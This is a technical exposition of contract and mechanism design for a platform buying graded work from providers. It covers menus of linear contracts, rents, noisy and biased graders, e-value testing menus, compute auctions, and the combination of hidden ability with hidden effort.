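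*Government Intervention in Production and Incentives Theory* (1987), a survey by Caillaud, Guesnerie and colleagues, explains that under single crossing and some technical conditions, a regulator can find payments that make every type choose its intended output if and only if that output never falls as the type improves. The survey also describes a worker-run firm that maximises income per head. The regulator wants more productive firms to employ more people, but more productive firms of this kind prefer to employ fewer, so a menu is useless.

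### How rent accumulates

Take a provider whose ability is a small amount $\delta$ above $\theta$. It can deliver whatever a provider of ability $\theta$ delivers with $\delta$ less effort, which saves it about $e(\theta)\,\delta$. The platform has to leave it at least that much more than its neighbour earns, or it will take the neighbour's contract. Adding up these steps from the bottom gives the rent of a provider with ability $\theta$:

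$$U(\theta) = \int_0^{\theta} e(x)\,dx$$

The most able provider's rent depends on how much effort the platform asks of all less able providers. If the platform asks every type for an effort of 1, a provider of ability $\theta$ earns a rent of $\theta$. The rent averages 0.5, so the platform gives up half of the gain it would have if it could see ability.

It can do better by asking less of the weaker providers. Effort at ability $\theta$ adds to the rent of every abler provider, and a share $1 - \theta$ of providers are abler. The platform's expected profit is therefore

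$$\int_0^1 \left[\theta + e(\theta) - \frac{e(\theta)^2}{2} - (1-\theta)\,e(\theta)\right] d\theta$$

where the last term is the rent. The best effort at each ability solves $1 - e - (1 - \theta) = 0$, so $e(\theta) = \theta$.

Only the provider with ability 1 makes the first-best effort. No provider is more able, so asking more of the top provider doesn't raise anyone else's rent. Everyone else works too little, and the least able provider makes no effort. Economists call this pattern "no distortion at the top". Caillaud and colleagues find the same pattern in regulated monopoly prices, which exceed the full social cost of production for every firm except the most productive.

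### The menu

A provider with ability $\theta$ has to receive $\theta^2$, which covers its cost of $\theta^2/2$ and its rent of $\theta^2/2$. The platform can arrange this with a menu in which the provider picks any share $m$ from 0 to 1, pays a fee of $m^2$ and receives $m$ times its grade.

A provider that has picked the share $m$ makes an effort of $m$, because each unit of effort then adds $m$ to its pay. Its profit is

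$$m(\theta + m) - m^2 - \frac{m^2}{2} = m\theta - \frac{m^2}{2}$$

which is largest at $m = \theta$. Each type therefore picks the contract intended for it. The formula allows the provider to change its effort along with its contract, so it also rules out double deviations. A provider with ability 0.8, for instance, makes 0.32 with its own contract, 0.275 with the contract meant for 0.5 and 0.30 with the one meant for 1.

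| Ability | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the grade | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Fee | 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Quality delivered | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Pay after the fee | 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Provider's rent | 0 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| Platform's profit | 0 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Profit if ability were visible | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

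The platform's profit averages 2/3, compared with 1 if it could see ability. Half of the difference goes to providers as rent, and the other half is value lost because most providers work less than the efficient amount.

Laffont and Tirole's firms face the same kind of choice. According to Caillaud and colleagues, each firm chooses a fixed payment and the share of its costs it will bear, and the more productive firms choose a larger share.

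### Why unbiased noise costs nothing here

Suppose the grade is $g = q + \varepsilon$, where the error $\varepsilon$ averages zero whatever the provider does. Many contracts that work with exact measurement then fail. With exact measurement, the platform could ask a provider with ability 0.5 for a quality of exactly 1 and refuse to pay for anything else. Caillaud and colleagues call such a scheme "knife-edged", because with the slightest measurement error a provider that delivered the promised quality would miss the target.

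Grading errors don't change the menu. A provider with share $m$ receives $m(q + \varepsilon) - m^2$, and $m\varepsilon$ averages zero, so a risk-neutral provider chooses the same contract and effort as before. The platform's average profit is still 2/3. The platform needs to know only that the errors average zero, so a very noisy grader works as well as a perfect one.

In the bonus contracts, by contrast, grader A's errors raised the provider's rent. That rent came from the rule that payments can't be negative, and this menu includes negative payments.

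A pass-or-fail grade also fits if quality is the chance that the work is good. Grader A passes work of quality $q$ with probability $0.2 + 0.7q$. If the platform counts a pass as $0.8/0.7 \approx 1.14$ and a fail as $-0.2/0.7 \approx -0.29$, the rescaled grade averages exactly $q$. This works because the grader's error rates are known and the same for everyone.

Caillaud, Guesnerie and Rey (1992), in *Noisy Observation in Adverse Selection Models*, study when menus paid on a noisy measurement work in general. If a menu of linear contracts works, it works for any unbiased noise. Quadratic contracts, which also use the square of the measurement, work if the principal knows the variance of the noise. The paper gives sufficient conditions for linear contracts to implement a given plan, and necessary conditions for both kinds.

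In the running model with exact measurement, the platform could replace the menu with one rule that pays $q^2/4$, since a provider with ability $\theta$ delivers $q = 2\theta$ and should receive $\theta^2$. If the platform applies this rule to a noisy grade, errors with variance $\sigma^2$ raise the average payment by $\sigma^2/4$. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the platform overpays by an average of 0.06 per job, nearly a tenth of its average profit. A platform that knows the variance can subtract this amount if the variance is the same at every quality.

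The contracts in the menu are the tangent lines to the curve $q^2/4$. Because the curve bends upwards, each line lies below it except at the point of contact, so a provider can't do better by taking another type's line. The 1987 survey gives the general condition that each type's line must touch that type's indifference curve at the intended outcome, and that no line may cross another type's indifference curve.

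Some plans fail that condition. Suppose the platform has little use for quality above 1.5 and so wants abler providers to make less effort, with $e = 1 - \theta/2$. Quality still rises with ability, from 1 to 1.5, so the plan is feasible with exact measurement. But under linear contracts a provider's effort equals its share, so abler providers would have to choose smaller shares, and they won't because a larger share is worth more to a provider with more ability. A quadratic rule that pays $2g - g^2/2$, less a constant, leads every provider to choose the intended effort. Grading errors lower the average payment by half their variance, but a platform that knows the variance can add that amount back.

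### Fees that the provider can't pay

The menu includes a fee, which conflicts with limited liability. Even if the platform deducted the fee from the payment, a bad grade would leave the provider owing money. Suppose the grading errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. A provider with ability 0.5 who makes the intended effort earns an average grade of 1, but owes the platform money whenever the grade falls below 0.5, which happens 16% of the time. A provider with ability 0.25 owes money 31% of the time.

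If the platform forgives these debts, providers keep the gains from lucky grades but no longer bear the losses from unlucky ones, so they take larger shares than the platform intended. With the same noise, a provider with no ability would choose a share of about a third, make an effort of 0.11 and gain 0.03 on net, although the platform wanted it to take no share. Noise is costly again because it makes the forgiven debts larger.

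Laffont and Tirole's model has no limited liability constraint, as Carroll and Meng (2016) point out in *Robust Contracting with Additive Noise*. In Carroll and Meng's model, payments can't be negative, the agent sees the error before choosing its effort, and the principal knows only that the errors average zero and how bad the worst one could be. They prove that if errors have no upper limit, the best guarantee comes from a contract that gets the same effort from the agent whatever the error is. One such contract pays nothing up to a certain output, after which the payment rises in a straight line. With an effort cost of $e^2/2$ and a worst error of $-0.5$, their formula gives the principal a guarantee of 0.125, compared with 0.5 if there were no errors. The guarantee shrinks towards zero as the worst possible error becomes more negative.

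### Providers who dislike risk

Suppose that a risk-averse provider values uncertain pay at the average minus $r/2$ times the variance, where $r$ measures how much it dislikes risk. A share of $m$ gives its pay a variance of $m^2\sigma^2$, so it picks the share

$$m = \frac{\theta}{1 + r\sigma^2}$$

and makes less effort than a risk-neutral provider would. If $r\sigma^2 = 1$, every provider halves its share and its effort, and the platform's average profit falls from 0.67 to 0.58. The platform can't recover this loss by changing the fees. Working out the best linear menu again with the cost of risk included gives the same fee of $m^2$ for each share.

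So the grader's accuracy is worth something after all, unless $r$ is close to zero, as it would be for a large company.

### Graders that favour some providers

Errors that average zero across all providers can still be biased for each one. Suppose one writer has an ability of 0.8 and writes plainly, and the grader scores her work 0.3 too low. Another has an ability of 0.2 and writes florid prose, which the grader scores 0.3 too high. Under the menu, each writer picks a share based on ability plus the grader's bias, which is 0.5 for both. They make the same effort and get the same average grade of 1 and the same average pay, but she delivers a quality of 1.3 and he delivers 0.7.

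No rescaling can fix this. Adding 0.3 to every grade would correct hers but make his less accurate. A different menu wouldn't help either, since the two writers face identical choices and will always make the same one. The platform needs other evidence about quality, such as a second check.

Bias that depends on ability isn't always bad for the platform. If a grader scored only effort, abler providers would have no advantage to exploit and would earn no rent. A platform that knew this could pay for an effort of 1 from everyone and keep the full first-best profit. The bias hurts the platform in the writers' case because it hides which writer is better and the platform can't undo it.

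### Menus of tests

To choose the fees, the platform needed to know how ability is distributed, since $e = \theta$ is the right plan only if ability is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, design menus without that knowledge. In their model, the agent knows the quality of its product, but the principal, a regulator, sees only the result of a trial. Nothing the agent does after signing affects the result, so the model has hidden ability but no hidden effort.

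Suppose a company can spend $10 million on a drug trial that approves 80% of effective drugs and 5% of ineffective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless loses $5 million on average by running the trial, so it doesn't run it. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company gains $40 million on average. If companies then test 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs are useless. The false-approval rate is 5% in both cases, but companies test drugs they know are useless only in the second. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes ordinary testing as not incentive compatible, because it doesn't discourage a company from testing a known placebo.

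The remedy is to limit what a useless product can earn. Let $C$ be the cost of the trial and $f(Z)$ the reward for a result $Z$. The contract deters every company with a useless product if

$$E[f(Z) \mid \text{useless}] \le C$$

Dividing the reward by $C$ gives a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the product is useless. Statisticians call this an e-value and treat a large one as strong evidence that the product isn't useless. The regulator can therefore offer a menu of rewards, made up of every e-value multiplied by $C$, and let the company choose one.

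If a trial costs $C$ and approval is worth at most $R$, a company that knows its product is good picks an all-or-nothing reward based on a likelihood-ratio test with a false-approval rate of $C/R$. For a $10 million trial and a $1 billion market, that rate is 1%. With a $50 million market it is 20%, so the usual 5% standard would needlessly reject good drugs.

Bates and colleagues prove that a menu does best in the worst case if and only if it deters every company with a useless product. If nearly all applicants have useless products, a menu that attracts them loses money, while one that deters them can't do worse than zero. They also prove that the largest such menu is best when the regulator's benefit from good products rises linearly with the reward. Unlike Laffont and Tirole's regulator, this one isn't trying to reduce the profits of good companies. Risk aversion also does less harm here,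 because a risk-averse company with a useless product still stays away, although some companies with good products may too.

Bates and colleagues apply the calculation to the US Food and Drug Administration, where the result depends heavily on how much approval is worth. They assume that trials cost $50 million in total and that approval is worth $10 billion. If the agency requires two successful trials, a company with a placebo loses $44 million on average. If it requires only one success out of two, the company gains $444 million on average. This is a simplified model of the agency's rules, which leave its reviewers a lot of discretion.

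Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, study contracts where evidence builds up over time and the agent can stop whenever it likes. They prove that, when the reward comes at the end, a contract deters useless products under every stopping rule if and only if the reward divided by the entry cost is an e-process. An e-process is a running score that is an e-value no matter when the agent stops, like the running total $E$ in the promised-service-level contract.

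They also let the principal pay at milestones. The probability that a useless product's evidence ever reaches a level $a$ is at most $1/a$, so promising $r$ at that level pays a useless product at most $r/a$ on average. If entry costs 10, the principal could promise 50 when the evidence reaches 10 and another 100 when it reaches 20. Each promise pays a useless product at most 5 on average, so together they pay it no more than the entry cost.

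### Providers who are unsure of their own work

Few providers know for certain whether their work is good. In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025) assume that each agent knows only the chance $w$ that its proposal is useless. The principal would like to give agents with a low $w$ a lenient test and agents with a high $w$ a strict one, but then every agent would claim a low $w$ to get the lenient test. So Shi and colleagues attach a reward and a fee to each test.

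Suppose a strict test passes 1% of useless proposals and 25% of good ones, while a lenient test passes 10% and 64%. Passing either test earns a reward of 100. The fee is 5.80 for the strict test and 35 for the lenient one.

| | Strict test | Lenient test |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist's chance of passing ($w = 0.2$) | 20.2% | 53.2% |
| Optimist's expected profit | 14.40 | 18.20 |
| Pessimist's chance of passing ($w = 0.8$) | 5.8% | 20.8% |
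| Pessimist's expected profit | 0 | −14.20 |

The optimist chooses the lenient test, and the pessimist either prefers the strict one or is indifferent between the two. Single crossing holds again because an agent's expected profit falls linearly in $w$, and falls faster under the lenient test.

Shi and colleagues prove that a menu separates the types if and only if each type's profit from its own contract is a strictly convex, decreasing and non-negative function of $w$. The rent of $\theta^2/2$ in the running model is convex for the same reason, since it is the maximum over $m$ of the lines $m\theta - m^2/2$.

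They also show that separating the types can cost almost nothing more than offering everyone the contract designed for the most pessimistic agent. An optimist values the lenient test itself, so the principal doesn't have to pay much for honesty. That result requires the principal to control the rewards. If the market fixes the reward, the test limits which types the principal can separate. In one of their examples, where a good proposal shifts the result by half a standard deviation, the principal can separate only agents with at least a 33% chance of having a useless proposal.

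Shi and colleagues assume that the principal knows how often the test passes good proposals. For a platform, this means knowing the grader's true-pass and false-pass rates, and those rates must be the same for everyone. This menu would also fail with the two writers.

### Letting competitors set the fee

If several providers want the same job, the platform can let them bid. Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Games*, propose an auction for AI services, in which sellers decide how much computation a model uses to answer a query. Each provider bids a price and the average quality it expects to deliver. The platform gives the job to the provider whose promised quality exceeds its price by the most. It then measures the quality of the work and pays

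$$\hat q - V_2$$

where $\hat q$ is an unbiased estimate of the quality delivered and $V_2$ is the quality minus price offered by the runner-up.

This is another linear contract, with a share of 1 and a fee of $V_2$. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that no provider can do better than by reporting its true quality, bidding its true cost and using the amount of computation that creates the most value after costs. The proof requires only that the estimate be unbiased, for the same reason as before.

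Suppose two providers from the running model, with abilities of 0.8 and 0.6, compete for a job. At full effort, they can offer the platform 1.3 and 1.1 after covering their costs. The abler one wins, exerts effort of 1 and delivers quality of 1.8. The platform pays it $1.8 - 1.1 = 0.7$, which leaves it 0.2 after its costs. The platform keeps 1.1, compared with 0.96 if it had offered the menu to the abler provider alone. If the other provider had won by exaggerating its quality, it would have owed the platform 1.3 and lost 0.2, because the platform pays for measured quality whatever the provider promised.

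Artola Velasco and colleagues simulated the auction and today's market, in which users pay for computation, with small open models answering school-level maths problems. For nine models without built-in reasoning, the auction raised the value that users received by 29% and cut providers' profits by 28%, compared with today's market. For three reasoning models, users gained only 2.8% and providers' profits tripled. A provider's gain depends on how close the runner-up is, so it is hard to predict whether a particular company would want to join.

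The auction shares the menu's weaknesses. A low estimate can make the payment negative, and a risk-averse provider would want compensation for the noise. A grader that favours one provider's style would also give that provider an advantage in the bidding. The fee also depends on real competition. If the two providers agreed that the weaker one would bid as though it could offer only 0.2, the platform's profit would fall from 1.1 to 0.2.

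## Hidden ability and hidden effort together

A provider who takes a contract meant for another type can also choose how hard to work under it. The linear menus above allowed for this, because a provider's effort under a linear contract depends only on the share it picks. With other contracts, a menu can fail if the platform treats the two problems separately, first finding a bonus that makes each type work and then adding fixed payments that make each type prefer its own contract. Even if the menu passes both tests, a provider may gain by taking another type's contract and changing its effort at the same time.

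### A menu that fails

Suppose a provider can again run a small, medium or large language model, whose work passes grader A 55%, 69% or 83% of the time, respectively. Running these models costs a more able provider 0, 0.5 and 1, and a less able provider 0, 1 and 3. The platform wants the more able provider to run the large model and the less able provider to run the medium model.

Consider hidden effort alone. A bonus of 4 for a pass is enough to make the abler provider run the large model, and a bonus of 8 makes the less able one run the medium model. Now consider hidden ability alone, assuming that whoever takes a contract runs the model meant for it. The abler provider would net 5.02 from the bonus of 8 and only 2.32 from its own contract, so the platform adds a fixed payment of 2.75 to the bonus of 4. Call this the mixed contract, and the bonus of 8 the bonus contract. The providers'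 expected profits are:

| Model the provider runs | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abler provider, mixed contract | 4.95 | 5.01 | 5.07 |
| Abler provider, bonus contract | 4.40 | 5.02 | 5.64 |
| Less able provider, bonus contract | 4.40 | 4.52 | 3.64 |
| Less able provider, mixed contract | 4.95 | 4.51 | 3.07 |

The less able provider is supposed to take the bonus contract and run the medium model, which makes it 4.52. It would make less by keeping that contract and running the small model (4.40), or by taking the mixed contract and running either the large model, which that contract is designed for (3.07), or the medium model (4.51). But it would make 4.95 by taking the mixed contract and running the small model. This double deviation would cut the platform's profit from that provider from 8.48 to 5.05.

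The abler provider also cheats, by taking the bonus contract and running the large model. The platform gets the work it wanted but pays 6.64 instead of 6.07.

Changing the fixed payment doesn't help. The payment must be at least 3.32 to keep the abler provider away from the bonus contract, but any payment above 2.32 attracts the less able provider, who then idles. The contracts fail because a larger bonus is worth more to a provider who passes more often, so the platform can't give the larger one to the provider who passes less often. If it offers everyone a bonus of 8 and no fixed payment, both types run the intended models.

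### Making truth and obedience optimal together

Myerson (1982), in *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems*, worked out how to state the combined problem. The platform asks the provider for its type, then assigns it a contract and recommends an effort. Let $t_\theta$ be the contract and $e_\theta$ the recommended effort for type $\theta$. The scheme is incentive compatible if

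$$E[t_\theta(g)\mid e_\theta]-c(e_\theta,\theta)\;\ge\;E[t_{\theta'}(g)\mid e']-c(e',\theta)$$

for every other claim $\theta'$ and every effort $e'$. If the claim is true, this is the usual condition for hidden effort. If the provider lies but makes the effort recommended to the type it claims to be, it is the usual condition for hidden ability. The remaining cases are double deviations. In the example above, each provider has five alternatives to the intended behaviour, and two of the five are double deviations that neither separate test covers.

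By Myerson's revelation principle, the platform loses nothing by considering only schemes of this kind. Under any other arrangement, however many messages and contracts it involves, each type has a best response. The platform could instead ask for the provider's type, carry out that type's best response on its behalf, and recommend the effort that type would have chosen. If a provider could gain by lying, disobeying or both under the new scheme, it could have gained in the same way under the old one, so its original response would not have been its best.

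The principle reduces the number of schemes the platform must consider, but the platform must still rule out many deviations. *Optimal Coordination in Generalized Principal-Agent Problems* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2022) revisits Myerson's result that the best scheme can be found with a linear program when there are finitely many types and actions. With a continuous range of abilities and efforts, there are infinitely many possible deviations in both reported ability and effort.

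### Solving the problem in three steps

Chade and Swinkels showed that the separate solutions can often be combined, and gave a way to check when they can. In their model, a risk-averse provider of type $\theta$ chooses effort $a$ at a utility cost of $c(a,\theta)$. The cost of each extra unit of effort rises with effort and is lower for abler types. The platform bases pay on a signal that can differ from its eventual profit, so the model covers a platform that values good work but can base pay only on whether the grader passes it.

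Their method, which they call decoupling, has three steps.

1. For each type, each effort and each level of utility $u$ that the provider might end up with, find the cheapest pay scheme using Holmstrom's condition. Call the expected pay $C(a,u,\theta)$.
2. Treat $C$ as the cost of effort in an ordinary screening problem, and choose how much effort to ask of each type and how much rent to leave it.
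3. For each type, look up the pay scheme from the first step that delivers the chosen effort and utility.

The grader matters only in the first step. With a pass-or-fail grade, for example, the platform can measure effort by the quality it produces, so that $a$ is the chance of good work and the pass rate is $P = f + (s-f)a$. With square-root utility, the earlier formula for the price of risk becomes

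$$C(a,u,\theta) = \big(u + c(a,\theta)\big)^2 + P(1-P)\left(\frac{c_a(a,\theta)}{s-f}\right)^2$$

where $c_a$ is the marginal cost of effort. A platform that changes its grader has to recalculate the second term and then solve the screening problem again with the new costs. The value of good work doesn't appear here at all. It enters in the second step, where the platform compares it with $C$.

In the second step, a type's rent is the sum of the savings of all the types below it, as in the previous section. This calculation assumes that a provider who imitates a slightly less able one also copies its effort. That would be inaccurate for types that are far apart. Suppose effort $e$ costs one provider $e^2$ and another $e^2/2$. If the second imitates the first and makes the same effort, it gains $e^2/2$. But under the same contract it would prefer to work twice as hard, which raises its gain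 to $e^2$. If the first provider's costs were only 10% higher than the second's, working harder would add just 10% to the gain from imitation. As the types move closer together, this extra gain becomes negligible compared with the saving from making the same effort at a lower cost.

Chade and Swinkels published the method in 2024 with Henrique Castro-Pires, along with an algorithm. *Online Appendix for “Disentangling Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection”* describes how the algorithm works. It divides ability into 101 levels and guesses the utility of the most able type. It then works downwards, calculating each type's effort and the rent that this implies for the next type. If the least able type ends up with more or less than it could get elsewhere, the algorithm adjusts the guess and starts again.

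The appendix also covers which types to hire. Hiring slightly less able providers raises the rent of every more able provider, so the platform should stop hiring while the last provider hired is still profitable. When decoupling is valid and the cost $C$ is convex in effort and utility, the platform gains nothing by assigning contracts at random after the provider reports its type.

### Why abler types need stronger incentives

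The three steps consider only small deviations, so the platform has to check that no provider would benefit from a large double deviation. Chade and Swinkels prove that no provider would if the marginal cost of effort, measured at the effort recommended to each type, never falls as ability rises. They also assume that, under each contract, extra effort raises the provider's expected utility from pay by less and less.

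Abler types have lower marginal costs at any given effort, so to meet this condition the platform must ask them for enough extra effort that their marginal cost is at least as high as that of less able types. A provider works until its marginal cost equals its marginal reward, so abler types must face incentives at least as strong. The mixed contract violated the condition because it gave the abler provider the smaller bonus.

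To see why the condition is enough, suppose a provider plans to take a less able type's contract and work harder than it recommends. The provider would be paid at least as much for the same effort under the contract that recommends that effort. Under the less able type's contract, each hour beyond the recommended effort earns no more than that type's marginal cost. As the provider moves up through the contracts of the types in between, each extra hour earns the marginal cost of the type to whom the platform recommends it, which is at least as high. Once the provider is making the effort its chosen contract recommends, the ordinary screening argument shows that it would do at least as well by reporting its ability truthfully.

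The condition is also necessary for any pass-or-fail grade. The reward for a little more quality is then the bonus times $s - f$, however good the work already is, so abler types must have at least as large a bonus as less able types. More generally, the condition is necessary whenever the probability of each grade is linear in effort.

A scale with more grades gives the platform more freedom. In the previous section, a quadratic rule led more able providers to make less effort than others while still delivering higher quality. This worked even though their marginal cost fell with ability, because the rule reduced the reward for extra quality as quality rose. A single pass-or-fail grade can't reproduce this rule.

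Asking more able types for better work isn't enough by itself. The platform's numbers can illustrate an example from *Who and How?* (Castro-Pires, Kattwinkel and Knoepfle, 2025). Suppose good work is worth 20, producing it with probability $p$ costs $10(4-e^\theta)p^2$, and ability $\theta$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The provider is risk-neutral and can pay a fee. A platform that could contract directly on $p$, but couldn't see ability, would choose the probabilities below. The last row shows the bonus that would make each type choose its probability under a perfect grader.

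| Ability | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of good work | 25% | 27% | 31% | 41% | 78% |
| Bonus needed | 15.00 | 14.76 | 14.81 | 15.61 | 20.00 |

The chance of good work rises with ability throughout, but the bonus falls at first. A provider with an ability of 0.25 would therefore claim to have none, take the larger bonus and work harder than the platform expects from a provider with no ability. It would make 0.196 instead of 0.192. With grader A, the platform would have to divide every bonus by 0.7, and the bonus would still fall at first.

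The platform can deal with such a dip by adding the condition as a constraint. In this example, the best menu gives everyone with an ability below about 0.5 the same contract, with a bonus of about 14.8, and gives abler types larger bonuses. Economists call this ironing. Among types with the same contract, abler ones still deliver more quality because they find it easier to produce. On a longer grading scale, Chade and Swinkels find that ironing keeps the marginal incentive constant over a range of types while the pay schemes still vary. In some settings ironing covers every type. Gottlieb and Moreira (2022), in *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard*, derive a single contract for everyone when agents are risk-neutral and have limited liability.

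Ironing is less likely to be needed if the provider has good alternatives. Chade and Swinkels show that, under some conditions on costs, utility and the spread of ability, the marginal-cost condition holds automatically once the outside option is valuable enough. The provider is then well off whatever happens, and behaves almost as if it were risk-neutral over the sums at stake. Square-root utility satisfies their assumption about risk, but logarithmic utility doesn't. Good alternatives also make the first-order approach more likely to be valid.

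In the same setting, the platform asks less of any given provider when the pool of applicants is better. The risk-neutral model from the previous section has the same property. When ability ranged from 0 to 1, the platform asked a provider with an ability of 1 for an effort of 1. If ability were spread evenly from 0 to 2, the platform would ask that provider for no effort, because half of the applicants would be abler and would collect rent on any effort that provider made.

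### How the two distortions combine

Hidden effort and hidden ability each lead the platform to buy less effort than it would if it could observe both. The table compares their effects on the platform's average profit when $r\sigma^2 = 1$, using the menu for risk-averse providers from the previous section. An exact grade removes the risk that comes with hidden effort.

| | Exact grade | Noisy grade |
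|---|---|---|
| Ability visible | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Ability hidden | 0.67 | 0.58 |

Noise alone halves the first-best effort of 1, and hidden ability alone reduces it to $\theta$. Together they reduce it to $\theta/2$, so the two distortions compound. The profit losses partly overlap, however. Noise alone costs the platform 0.25 and hidden ability alone costs it 0.33, but together they cost 0.42, less than the sum of 0.58. This is because a platform that already buys little effort because of rents loses less when it must also pay for risk.

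In Chade and Swinkels' model, a better-off provider is usually more expensive to motivate. This model leaves out that effect because its provider dislikes risk equally whether it is rich or poor. For example, the earlier provider has square-root utility, an effort cost of 2 and an outside option worth 4. With a perfect grader, getting it to work raises the platform's bill from 16 to 38.25, an increase of 22.25. If a rent has already raised its utility to 5, the increase is 26.25, from 25 to 51.25.

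Both reasons for buying less effort appear in the condition for the best effort at ability $\theta$, wherever the platform doesn't need ironing:

$$B'(a) - C_a(a,u,\theta) = \frac{-c_{a\theta}(a,\theta)}{h(\theta)}\int_\theta^{\bar\theta} C_u\,h(x)\,dx$$

The left-hand side is the value of a little more effort minus $C_a$, what that effort adds to pay. On the right, $-c_{a\theta}$ is the amount by which this effort raises the rent of each abler type, $C_u$ is what the platform pays to give a provider one more unit of utility, $h$ is the density of ability and $\bar\theta$ is the highest ability. The right-hand side is zero for the ablest type, which is the "no distortion at the top" result. But this type also has the largest rent, which raises $C_a$, so it works less than it would if only its effort were hidden.

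In insurance, the two distortions can also go in opposite directions. Chade and Swinkels consider a monopoly insurer whose customers differ in how accident-prone they are and choose how much care to take. Going uninsured is more attractive to safe customers than to risky ones, so the safest customers who buy insurance gain nothing from it, and the risky ones earn the rent.

The insurer can reduce that rent by offering safer customers less cover, which makes risky customers less tempted to pass as safe. With less cover, safer customers take more care. Hidden risk pushes care up in this way, whereas hidden ability pushed effort down in the employment case. But rent still makes a customer more expensive to motivate, which pushes care down.

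The balance depends on the customer. The riskiest customers earn a rent, and the insurer has no riskier customers to deter by distorting their contract. They take less care and buy more cover than they would if the insurer could see their risk but not their care. The opposite is true for the safest customers. A platform could face the same pattern if its ablest providers had much better offers elsewhere, since less able providers might then earn the rent.

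### A complete test for double deviations

The marginal-cost condition is sufficient in general but necessary only in special cases. Castro-Pires and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for a provider that can choose any probability distribution $\mu$ over outputs, at a cost $C(\theta,\mu)$ that depends on the distribution and the provider's type $\theta$. The provider could, for instance, aim for steady mediocre work or gamble on something excellent.

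This scheme extends Myerson's by also recommending what to do after a lie. It specifies a distribution $\mu_\theta$ for a provider of type $\theta$ who reports honestly, and a distribution $\mu_{\theta,\hat\theta}$ for one who claimed to be $\hat\theta$. The provider never admits to the lie, so the second recommendation is a bookkeeping device that represents the provider's best response to the contract meant for $\hat\theta$. This reduces each double deviation to a single lie followed by a known response.

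A menu is then incentive compatible if and only if it meets four conditions. Two are obedience conditions, one for honest providers and one for liars. The third is the envelope condition, which fixes the provider's expected profit $V$ at every type once the platform has chosen the lowest type's profit:

$$V(\theta) = V(\underline\theta) - \int_{\underline\theta}^{\theta}\frac{\partial C(x,\mu_x)}{\partial\theta}\,dx$$

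This is the familiar formula for rent. The fourth, generalized integral monotonicity, rules out profitable lies:

$$\int_{\hat\theta}^{\theta}\left[\frac{\partial C(x,\mu_{x,\hat\theta})}{\partial\theta}-\frac{\partial C(x,\mu_x)}{\partial\theta}\right]dx \ge 0$$

As a provider's ability gradually rises from $\hat\theta$ to $\theta$, whatever it does costs it less. The condition requires its total saving to be at least as large when it updates its claimed ability along the way as when it keeps claiming $\hat\theta$ and adjusts only its work.

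To use the result, the platform starts with the distribution it wants from each type. It calculates rents from the envelope condition and pay from honest providers' obedience, then works out each liar's best response to that pay and checks the inequality. Calculating pay is simpler than in most models because the provider can make small changes to its distribution in any direction. Obedience therefore determines the pay for every output that can occur, up to a constant, and the rent determines the constant.

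One of their examples shows that a menu can pass the full test but fail a simpler rule. Suppose output $x$ costs a provider $(1-\theta)x^2$. One contract pays 0.8 for an output of at least 1, and another pays 2 for an output of at least 2. Providers with an ability of 0.6 or more prefer the second contract, and less able ones prefer the first. A provider with an ability of 0.4 makes 0.2 under the first contract. Under the second it would produce nothing, because an output of 2 would cost it 2.4. This provider would therefore produce less under the contract meant for abler types, yet no provider wants to switch. The inequality also holds, because as ability rises from 0.4 to 0.8, a provider that updates its claim saves 1.0, while one that stays with the first contract saves only 0.4.

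### What a noisy grade changes

Castro-Pires and colleagues assume that the principal, here the platform, sees output itself and pays on it. This assumption matters most when erratic output costs the provider more than steady output. The platform can then ask each type for an exact output and pay almost nothing for anything less. Because a shortfall proves that the provider disobeyed, hidden effort costs the platform nothing extra.

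Suppose again that output $x$ costs $(1-\theta)x^2$, that each unit of output is worth 1 to the platform, and that ability $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5. The second row below gives the best targets.

| Ability | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target output | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Pay for reaching it | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Share in an equivalent linear contract | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
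| Fee in that contract | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

With a noisy grade, these targets fail like the knife-edged schemes in the previous section. The linear contracts in the last two rows give a risk-neutral provider the same incentives and average pay as the targets, and they still work when the grader's errors are unbiased. They work here because the share rises with ability. If the grade were exact, only the target would need to rise with ability.

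The four conditions can be adapted to a grader whose error rates are known and the same for all providers. The provider's utility from pay for each output is replaced by its average utility over all the grades that output might receive. The provider cares only about that average, so the argument about lies and obedience still applies. However, the platform can no longer choose the average freely. Under limited liability, a platform that uses grader A and pays a bonus of $b$ for a pass gives the provider an average utility of at least $0.2b$ for bad work.

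A further problem arises when the grader's errors depend on the provider's type. The appendix to the decoupling paper covers the case where the type affects the grade directly. The assumptions are that higher grades are evidence of both more effort and more ability, and that ability doesn't make effort less effective at raising the grade. Decoupling then works if an abler type's pay scheme crosses a less able type's only once, from below, so that it pays less for low grades and more for high ones. The assumption that higher grades are evidence of more ability fails if the grader marks down the better of two writers because she writes plainly.

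### When the same provider works every month

A platform that buys repeatedly from one provider faces more possible deviations, because the provider can act today on what it secretly did before. *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* (Tian, 2026) extends the joint conditions to repeated relationships, where they still consist of obedience, an envelope condition and integral monotonicity. The revelation principle changes, however, and the platform may have to ask for the provider's whole private history instead of only its current type. For example, a programmer who skimped on testing last month knows about weaknesses in the code that her current ability doesn't reflect.

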